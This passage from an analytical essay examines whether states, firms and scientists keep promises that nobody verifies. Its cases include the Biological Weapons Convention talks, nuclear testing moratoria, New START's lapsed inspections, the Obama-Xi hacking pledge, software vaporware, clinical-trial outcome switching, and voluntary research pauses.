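One argument for routine visits, described in CBW Events, is that a state expecting inspectors has a reason to keep its declarations accurate and up to date. If this is right, verification would lead even countries with nothing to hide to prepare their declarations more carefully.

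### A substitute for verification, or a step towards it?

The members disagree about whether better declarations would bring verification closer. Some regard voluntary measures, such as inviting foreign experts to review a laboratory, as a distraction from verification. Others see them as a way to test methods that future inspectors might use. Delegates also disagree about whether a "politically binding" declaration is optional. In the August 2025 talks, several delegations proposed settling this by making declarations mandatory, but some of the people Shearer's team interviewed would accept a legal duty to declare only as part of a wider agreement that included verification.

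These talks belong to a working group that the members created in 2022 to strengthen the convention. The group has 60 days of meetings over four years and decides everything by consensus, so one state can block the rest. In December 2025, Russia raised procedural objections at the members' annual meeting, which 119 delegations attended. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The chair closed the meeting on its first day, though it was scheduled for three, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The same day, the United States held a side event on its president's proposal to use artificial intelligence in verifying compliance with the convention, but many details remained unresolved.

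Russia wants states to include in their declarations any military biological work they carry out in other countries, as well as factories that make animal vaccines. The request for information about overseas work is not unreasonable in itself, and one person Shearer's team interviewed was interested in it in principle. But Russia had accused the United States of supporting weapons research in Ukraine, and in November 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it. Several interviewees considered the proposal politically motivated. They feared that it would cast suspicion on legitimate help for poorer countries' laboratories, and one warned that the answers could be used in disinformation. An honest state may therefore hesitate to disclose even harmless work if it expects a rival to misrepresent that work.

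In February 2026 the working group could not agree on whether its report should list past proposals for changing the declarations. Some delegations objected that others had refused to list proposals for voluntary measures, and wanted the same rule for both kinds of proposal. The dispute lasted until the final day of the August session, when Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider a compromise. They accepted an updated version that afternoon, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That completed the section on declarations, although the agreement is provisional until the members adopt the whole report.

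Verification remains more difficult. Some delegations argue that no effective system could rest on voluntary measures, while others would combine legal duties with less formal ones. In August 2026 the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding". In February it had proposed that verification cover only the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the convention's promise that members will share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. These countries see the convention as partly a bargain about access to technology, and they do not want inspectors to check only one side of it.

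By the end of August the members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the report's text. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the members adopt the report, a conference in 2027 would act on it by setting up another working group to discuss how to verify compliance with the convention.

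## Have states kept arms limits that nobody inspected?

In the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents promised, eight days apart, to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. A state that makes such a promise takes a bigger risk than one that files a yearly declaration about its germ laboratories, because it gives up weapons that its rival may secretly keep.

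### Short-range nuclear weapons

President George H. W. Bush went first, on 27 September. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and he worried that Moscow might lose control of its arsenal. He promised to bring home all the short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, that American ground forces held overseas, and to destroy them along with the rest of the US stock of those types. He also promised to stop deploying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, on surface ships and attack submarines under "normal circumstances", which left him free to put them back in a crisis.

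Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them on 29 January 1992, after Bush had announced a second round of cuts, mainly to long-range forces. Together these promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. It finished the promised withdrawals in 1992, and by the mid-1990s it had fewer than 1,000 tactical nuclear weapons of any kind. It finished the promised destruction of about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads in 2003.

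Russia has released much less information. The fullest public account came in 2007 from a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, whose figures can be set beside the pledges:

| Russian tactical weapons | Pledge of 1991–92 | Claim in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Eliminate all | Russia had "committed itself" to removing all |
| Air and missile defence | Eliminate half | Cut by 60% |
| Aircraft | Eliminate half | Cut by 50% |
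| Navy | Take all off ships and multipurpose submarines, eliminate a third | Cut by 30% on nuclear submarines |

The percentages are close to what Yeltsin promised, but the general didn't give the starting totals, so outsiders couldn't check them. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, a gap about five times the 1,850 weapons that Russia was thought to have in 2017.

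In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not publicly stated its progress in eliminating its artillery shells, mines and some other types of weapon. The complaint was about missing information, which is less serious than evidence of hidden weapons, and the department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat it. Russia had announced in May 2005 that all its tactical weapons were inside its own territory, but in June 2023 Vladimir Putin said that the first warheads had reached Belarus. The 2005 announcement may well have been true at the time, and it included no promise to keep the weapons in Russia.

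One part of the exchange was easier to confirm. In December 1991 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to send all the Soviet tactical weapons on their soil to Russia by 1 July 1992, and all three did. Russia was receiving the weapons and wanted every one of them, so it was able to check for missing ones and had reason to do so.

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents the exchange as an alternative model of arms control. It was quick, whereas START had taken nine years to negotiate. But neither side had much to gain by cheating. American shells in Germany could reach only Germany and its newly friendly neighbours, and Moscow had its own reasons to collect warheads from republics that were about to become independent. Bush's cuts made sense even if Gorbachev did nothing. Unlike a state in the assurance game described earlier, Bush did not need to be two-thirds sure that his rival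 would cooperate.

Satellites could track trains and monitor storage sites, but they were unlikely to find a few hundred warheads that Russia had decided to keep. Both sides made very large reductions, but there was proof of completion only for the United States. Bush's reservation about a crisis also matters more now, because Congress has since ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy's attack submarines.

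Limited inspections might still help. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes that Russia and the United States inspect a few pairs of storage sites that both sides say are empty. Inspectors would have up to 12 hours at each site and could use radiation detectors on objects the host had covered. Such a visit could confirm that a suspicious bunker near a border contains no warheads, though it would not reveal how many Russia has.

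### The first pause in nuclear testing

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect than a warhead in a bunker. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The two Western governments had offered to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. None of the three set off a declared nuclear explosion for almost three years after that.

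The promises loosened over time. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 to prepare for new tests. Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him at dinner in front of the other guests. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and carried out the first test on 1 September. More than 50 tests took place in about nine weeks, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

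Khrushchev could claim that he had withdrawn a promise instead of breaking it secretly, and he could point to the French tests. But two days' notice was of little use to the Americans. They managed a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union, which had gained this head start by preparing in secret. American aircraft and listening stations could detect a large explosion within hours, but they could not detect preparations for one, which the moratorium did not forbid.

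In March 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. He said a free country could not keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that might never happen. A moratorium may therefore be harder on an open society than on a closed one, even if both keep it. In June 1963, however, he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provided for no inspectors because each side trusted its own instruments to detect such explosions. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes.

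During the first pause, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out some 35 "hydronuclear" experiments in 1960 and 1961. In each, a weapon's core briefly began a chain reaction that released less energy than half a kilogram of TNT. Eisenhower had accepted the argument that these were not weapons tests. The Soviet Union could not have detected them, and the laboratory did not publish an account until 1987. The experiments probably did the Soviet Union no harm, but they show how a government that thinks it is keeping a promise can interpret it in its own favour when nobody is checking.

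### Testing since the 1990s

Gorbachev's speech of 5 October 1991 also announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Russia later extended. The United States held its last declared test in September 1992. France and China held theirs in 1996, shortly before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, and on-site inspections can't begin until it does.

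The treaty's monitoring network is already working. Kommersant's *WSJ*, which relays and adds to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says the network had more than 300 stations by February 2026, including some in China, and can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 30 times as powerful.

A nuclear explosion can be too small for other countries to confirm, even when the state responsible announces it. India said it had tested two devices of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but seismologists abroad found no sign of the tests. Tremors can also be mistaken for tests. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test after a tremor near the Novaya Zemlya test site. Seismologists in several countries located it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. Because independent scientists had the data, the dispute ended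 quickly, and the CIA accepted within three months that the tremor had not been a nuclear explosion.

#### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he said that Russia and China were testing secretly. His energy secretary said the planned American tests would not involve a nuclear explosion. In November Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing for tests, but said Russia would not be the first to resume testing.

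The United States now makes the more specific charge that China set off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, repeated the charge at the United Nations on 8 October 2026, along with a contested 2019 assessment that Russia had also tested in secret. China denies the charge.

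A 10-ton explosion would be one-fiftieth of the smallest size that the international network can reliably detect. American intelligence may have better instruments near the Chinese site, but outsiders cannot judge evidence they haven't seen. Yeaw also argued that the treaty's monitoring system is not good enough to check compliance with a complete ban. The two positions are compatible, because a sensor can pick up a small tremor without establishing what caused it. But a government that wants to discredit a treaty as unverifiable has a reason to be confident about faint evidence of cheating.

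How much a state would gain from a test depends on the test's size and on what the state already knows. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that no country could be confident in a new, modern hydrogen bomb without tests of several kilotons, which monitors would probably detect. Tests of a few tons might still help with safety, or with designs for small battlefield weapons. China would probably learn more from such a test than the United States would, since China has declared 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000.

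All five long-established nuclear powers appear to have kept a moratorium on nuclear testing for 30 years, at least for large explosions. The evidence is too poor to say whether they have kept it for very small ones.

Diplomats are trying to narrow that gap. On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on ways to detect tests of any size. CNN reported in October that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine. Kommersant reports that Washington wants to install radiation and seismic sensors and planned a September experiment in Nevada to improve them. American and Chinese officials have met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings this year to discuss the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*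 (2026).

### New START as its checks disappeared

New START took effect in 2011 with inspectors. The checks later ended in stages while the limits stayed the same, so the treaty is unusually good evidence of what inspection had contributed.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. According to TASS's *FACTBOX*, Russia argued that Western sanctions had made it almost impossible for its inspectors to reach the United States, because of flight bans, visa problems and difficulties in paying for services. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep observing the numerical limits.

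Russia also stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States later withheld most of its own. The State Department's yearly reports to Congress became less certain as the information dried up:

| Period | What the United States could use | Its judgement on Russia's deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to March 2020 | Inspections, exchanged data, national technical means | Within the limit once it applied, in 2018 |
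| March 2020 to February 2023 | Exchanged data, national technical means | Probably below the limit at the end of 2022 |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | National technical means | Possibly above it by a small number for part of 2024 |

The main difficulty is that one missile can carry several warheads. Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not what is under a missile's nose cone. The treaty let an American inspector choose a Russian missile and count the covered objects on top of it. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so a slight change in loading could have put Russia over it.

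Independent estimates do not settle whether the limit was kept. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* gives a figure of around 1,720 deployed strategic warheads for mid-2025. This is above the limit, but it includes about 200 weapons at bomber bases, and New START counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry. Counting roughly 1,510 warheads on missiles and one for each of a few dozen bombers brings the total to about the limit, and an estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by 50 in either direction.

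Russia had about 1,110 more strategic warheads in storage that it could have loaded onto missiles and bombers. Adding a few dozen would have made little difference to a country that already had more than 1,500. A large increase might have mattered, but it would have required moving hundreds of warheads to missile bases and submarine ports over many months, with a fair chance that American intelligence would notice. The State Department was confident that nothing on that scale happened in 2024. National technical means were probably good enough for a few years by the standard Gleason describes, detecting violations that could alter the strategic balance.

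Russia also had doubts about the United States. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States met the limits partly by excluding 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers that it had converted. Russia considered the conversions illegitimate. Both sides knew that the tubes and bombers existed but disagreed about whether they counted toward the limits.

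### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, provided the United States did too. Trump declined to extend what he called a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*. He did not specify the violation in that remark, and Russia's refusal of inspections would be enough to justify the accusation even if Russia had no warheads above the limit.

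When New START expired, Russia said it would observe the limits for the time being, while the United States wanted a new arrangement that included China (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to resume contacts between their armed forces. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither government published the deal's terms, so outsiders could not tell what would have counted as breaking it.

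American and Russian officials met in Washington and then Geneva that month, and a senior US official called the Geneva meeting "a little bit more substantive", according to AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026). China also sent a delegation to Geneva, but its ambassador rejected three-way negotiations as unfair to a country with a much smaller arsenal.

The six months had ended by August with little result. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. Its source said that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. According to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis published after the November summit in Shenzhen, Putin proposed keeping the central limits to give negotiators time, but talks on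 a successor treaty have not begun.

The United States has been preparing so that it can exceed the old limits. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to make submarine launch tubes ready to hold missiles again, but barred the navy from committing the money before March 2026. Such work takes time and is partly public, so Russia will probably know about it long before the extra missiles go to sea. Russia could load additional warheads with much less warning. Russia's statement that it is observing the limits is now the weaker of the two forms of reassurance, because no treaty binds it to them and it never said how long "temporarily" would last.

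On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and set no limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests a more specific promise, under which all three countries would voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it filled every launcher it has. The countries could do much of the counting by satellite, since launchers are large. China would give up very little at first, so its agreement would reveal little about its present intentions. The promise might become more informative in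 the 2030s, if China's forces approached the limit and China had to either stop expanding them or explain why it would not.

### A pledge about hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by computer to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so an American firm that found a Chinese hacker in its network had to know what the stolen files were for before it could say China had broken the pledge. Governments face a similar difficulty with the ban on biological weapons.

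FireEye, an American security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks in which it saw suspected Chinese groups at work had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The fall looked encouraging at first, but its steepest part began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye listed several other possible causes of the fall. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers, while his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit officials signalled that they were considering sanctions. The hackers may also have become fewer and more skilful, in which case part of the fall would reflect fewer detections rather than less theft.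 Another security company, CrowdStrike, said that it had blocked attempts against seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after Xi and Obama announced the pledge, starting the day after the announcement.

The pledge probably contributed to the decline immediately afterwards, because the threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to make it and to be seen keeping it, but it can't explain why the decline started earlier. The threat also weakened once the United States was imposing tariffs on China for other reasons. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from dozens of companies over more than a decade.

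A stolen design can save a company years of research, so the gain from cheating was high, and Beijing had to restrain the many people who stood to benefit. The chance of detection was moderate. In 2015, victims whose breaches were investigated by Mandiant, part of FireEye, took a median of 146 days to discover an intruder, and some thefts were never discovered. The secrets had already been taken by the time a company found the intruder and the government decided whom to blame.

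### Breaches that nobody found

In all of these histories, a state that broke a promise and was never caught appears to have kept it. This bias is worst for the promises that are hardest to monitor.

Suppose that states secretly break half of their promises, and that observers eventually discover a share d of the breaches. The chance that a promise with a clean record has really been kept is then

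0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − d)] = 1/(2 − d)

If observers find nine breaches in ten, a clean record raises the chance that a state is complying from 50 to 91 per cent. If they find one in ten, it raises the chance only to 53 per cent. Thirty years without a detected large explosion is therefore strong evidence that the nuclear powers have stopped setting them off, but the lack of a proven 10-ton explosion in that time is only weak evidence that they have stopped tests of that size.

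The share discovered also depends on the country. Historians know about the American hydronuclear experiments because Los Alamos published an account of them, and about Khrushchev's meeting in July 1961 because Sakharov described it in his memoirs. China has produced no comparable account of its test site. A comparison of how well countries keep their word would therefore partly reflect whether they let their scientists publish.

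Unproven accusations, by contrast, can make states' compliance look worse than it was. The 1997 tremor would have been recorded as a Russian breach if seismologists had had less data, and it is still unclear whether the June 2020 event was a breach.

States also choose which promises to make. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly comply with arms agreements and other treaties because they mostly agree to do what they would have done anyway. Bush gave up shells that his army no longer needed, and the United States stopped testing when it had more data than any other country. Such promises can still calm a rival that didn't know how little the other state was giving up. But they are poor evidence of what a state would do if secretly breaking a promise offered it a large and lasting advantage. The Soviet Union came closer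 to that situation with biological weapons, and it broke its promise.

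## Do firms and scientists keep to the research plans they announce?

Firms and scientists leave better records of what happened to their plans than governments do. A company announces a product and then either sells it or doesn't, and researchers who register a medical trial usually publish what it measured. Their plans often don't turn out as announced, but there is usually no clear evidence that they lied.

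### Software that arrived late

In 2001 the marketing scholars Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao published a study of 123 important software products that firms had announced before release between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 47 per cent were more than three months late. The industry calls such products vaporware, particularly if they never appear.

Much of this lateness was probably unintended. The Standish Group, a consultancy, surveyed 8,000 American software projects in 1995. It found that 84 per cent missed their deadline, went over budget or lacked some planned features, and that firms cancelled more than 30 per cent before completion. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 firms that had missed a date, and found in 1997 that a firm's market value fell by 5.25 per cent on average when it announced the delay. A manager who expects that loss has some reason to name a realistic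 date.

Bayus, Jain and Rao used a game-theory model to show that some firms could benefit from falsely announcing a product they weren't ready to make, because the announcement could keep a competitor out of the market.

The bluff works only if most announcements are true. Suppose a newcomer would earn 20 if it entered the market alone and lose 6 if the established firm also launched. It stays out if it thinks the chance of a rival launch is at least 20/26, or about 77 per cent. Suppose also that half of established firms are developing the product and announce it, while a share q of the other half falsely claim to be developing it. An announcement is then true with probability 1/(1 + q), as in the earlier example of promises of restraint. The newcomer therefore stays out only if q is 30 per cent or less.

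An announcement can also backfire. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models firms that each have a private view of whether a new product will sell. A newcomer in that position might take a rival's announcement as a sign that the market is worth entering.

It is hard to prove that an announced plan was a bluff. In 1964 IBM announced a very fast computer, later called the System/360 Model 91, while a much smaller company, Control Data, was already selling a fast computer. IBM delivered the first Model 91 in 1967. Control Data sued, complaining that customers had put off buying its computers to wait for one that did not yet exist, and IBM settled the case in 1973. IBM did build the machine, so it may have misjudged how hard that would be, wanted to keep customers from buying Control Data's computers, or both.

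Competitors can judge an announced plan by how much the firm has already committed to it. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals*, found that investors valued announcements backed by evidence that made them hard to reverse, and ignored those without it. A firm's reputation may help too. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, show that even product announcements that are cheap talk can convey some information about quality when a firm has a reputation to consider.

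### What medical trials set out to measure

Before a medical trial begins, its organisers list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, in a public, time-stamped register. They name one or two as primary outcomes, which they will mainly use to judge the treatment, and the rest as secondary. This makes it harder to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the results.

Researchers can be strongly tempted to depart from their announced plans and report only the results that look good. They usually call a result significant if luck alone would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time. If they test a useless drug on 12 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Readers who see only that outcome will think the drug works.

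Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans researchers had made beforehand. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the report disclosed the change. By this standard, the reports gave 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones correctly. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

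Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials. That proportion, 87 per cent, overstates the problem, because one undeclared change to a minor outcome was enough to prompt a letter. The journals' response is more troubling, because they published only 23 of the letters even though all five had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received.

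Larger and newer audits have found the same problem. *Discrepancy review* cites pooled estimates that 29 to 37 per cent of publications had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. These estimates draw on more than 6,000 publications, mostly in clinical medicine. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers trials of digestive and liver disease, and *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* covers malaria. The cancer figure below comes from a 2017 analysis described in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*.

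| Field | Sample | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading journals | 67 trials | A planned primary outcome missing | 19% |
| Cancer | 216 trials | Outcomes switched | 18% |
| Digestive and liver disease | 285 trials | A major discrepancy in a primary outcome | 27% |
| Malaria | 466 publications | Primary outcomes completely different | 27% |

The definitions differ, so the table can't show which field is most honest. But roughly a fifth to a third of trials did not keep to their registered main outcome.

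Some changes have good reasons, such as a trial recruiting too few patients or a measuring device proving unreliable. Researchers could report these reasons, but in the malaria audit only four publications gave specific reasons for changing a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching affected results. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials, which would be unlikely if the changes were honest accidents.

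Registration makes such changes visible because the original plan stays on record. Rivals could detect changes in a government's research plan in the same way if they kept dated copies and compared each new edition with the last. But Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours to make the comparison for each trial, and most readers of a medical journal will not spend that long.

#### Results that never appeared

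Late results are much easier to spot. American law requires many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's register, within a year of the last patient's final check on the primary outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by 16 September 2019. Only 40.9 per cent had reported results on time, and 63.8 per cent had reported them at all.

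The US Food and Drug Administration could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results were reported late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have raised over $4 billion, but found no record of any fine.

Poor organisation probably explains much of the lateness. Sponsors with the most registered trials were far more likely to report on time than those with the fewest, and companies did better than universities. The government's own trials did worst, with 31.4 per cent on time. Small states have had similar trouble with their declarations about biological research. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported, which is consistent with some companies hiding disappointing results.

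On 30 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to publish trial results. Of the trials highly likely to fall under the rules, 29.6 per cent had no results (FDA, 2026). The figure for 2019 was 36 per cent, but the two counts used different methods. The agency had imposed no fines for missing results in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

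Sponsors that miss a deadline for reporting trial results are almost certain to be exposed, because anyone can find overdue trials on the register. But exposure has had almost no consequences for sponsors, and many have therefore missed their deadlines.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. One reason was the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's main American association responded in 1989 with a voluntary code called Responsible Care. The code covered pollution and safety rather than research, but it is a good test of what happens when companies judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises.

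The code contained more than 100 management practices and required "ongoing reduction" of waste, without specifying how much. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive. The association didn't require anyone else to check the assessment. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

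King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members in 1990. King and Lenox had predicted this, because a company with a poor record gains most from being a member alongside cleaner ones. After an accident, it could cite its membership to argue that it had followed accepted practice. Shared membership would also make it harder for outsiders to tell which companies were making a real effort. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to be members, probably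 because a bad reputation for the industry would hurt them most.

This is only limited evidence that the code attracted weak performers, because every member of the association had to adopt it and many of the dirtier firms may have joined for other reasons. King and Lenox found no later influx of polluters and no sign that clean firms were leaving.

Their more damaging finding was that members improved no faster than other firms. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. A company the public already considers responsible may feel less pressure to clean up.

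By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King observes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful industry programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

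### The semiconductor roadmap

Computer-chip manufacturers had a better reason to publish accurate plans. In 1992 the American industry association brought together engineers from competing companies to work out what chips would require over the following 15 years. European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies joined at the end of the 1990s, and the last edition of the plan came out in 2016.

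For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap gave a target year, the size of the smallest features, and what the machines and materials would have to do. Red marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers and university laboratories could therefore see where to direct their research.

A chipmaker can't print smaller features without new machines, which take suppliers years to develop. A supplier that was ready two years early would have no customers, and one two years late could delay the whole industry. If chipmakers gave a false date, they would get the wrong machines, so they had the same reason to be truthful as the honest job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example.

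Companies also had to reveal fairly little for the roadmap. It set targets for the whole industry without showing which company would reach them first or how. When a new chip went on sale, competitors could buy one, cut it open and measure its features under a microscope.

Manufacturers reached features of 180 nanometres in 1999, two years earlier than the roadmap's 1994 edition had forecast. Each company knew its competitors' targets and had a reason to reach them first. Other forecasts were too optimistic. Chipmakers did not print with extreme ultraviolet light on a large scale until the end of the 2010s, although the roadmap had forecast that they would be using it before 2010.

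The shared plan became less useful as fewer companies made the most advanced chips. About 20 did so in 2001, but only four did by the mid-2010s. Those four were large enough customers to settle their requirements with suppliers privately.

### Scientists who agreed to wait

Scientists have sometimes promised publicly not to do certain research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

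A second pause began in January 2012, when 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that might help H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The signatories included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose laboratories had alarmed governments by creating strains that could spread between ferrets. They first promised to pause for 60 days, then extended the pause until January 2013 while governments considered new safety rules.

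No breach of either pause is known. Undiscovered breaches are less of a worry than with weapons, because scientists usually want to publish their work. A scientist could have done a forbidden experiment and published it after the pause, but few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and colleagues, students and funders would probably have noticed.

Scientists gave up little in either pause. The 1974 pause lasted about seven months, and the two bird-flu teams had already finished their most important experiments before theirs. One group of biologists was less careful when it had more to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the insulin gene in bacteria and used a DNA carrier that the government had not yet certified as safe. The scientists said they had misunderstood the rules, and they destroyed the material. The incident became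 public within months.

#### The gene-edited babies

Human gene editing was harder to restrain. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. In 2017 the US National Academies said that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, but neither statement was a promise by everyone able to do the work.

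He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, altered a gene in human embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 the world learned that a woman had given birth to twin girls from those embryos. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy. Some had advised him against the work, but none made what they knew public.

He Jiankui entered the experiment in the Chinese trial register only on 8 November 2018, months after the pregnancy began, so the entry gave no advance warning. It helped a journalist uncover the story later that month. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, which may deter others.

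Many of the scientists best able to do the experiments signed the 1974 and 2012 statements. By 2018, gene-editing tools were cheap and many fertility clinics could handle embryos. One person outside the group that had called for restraint was therefore enough to defeat that restraint, even though almost every other scientist kept to the norm.

### Why competition law distrusts shared plans

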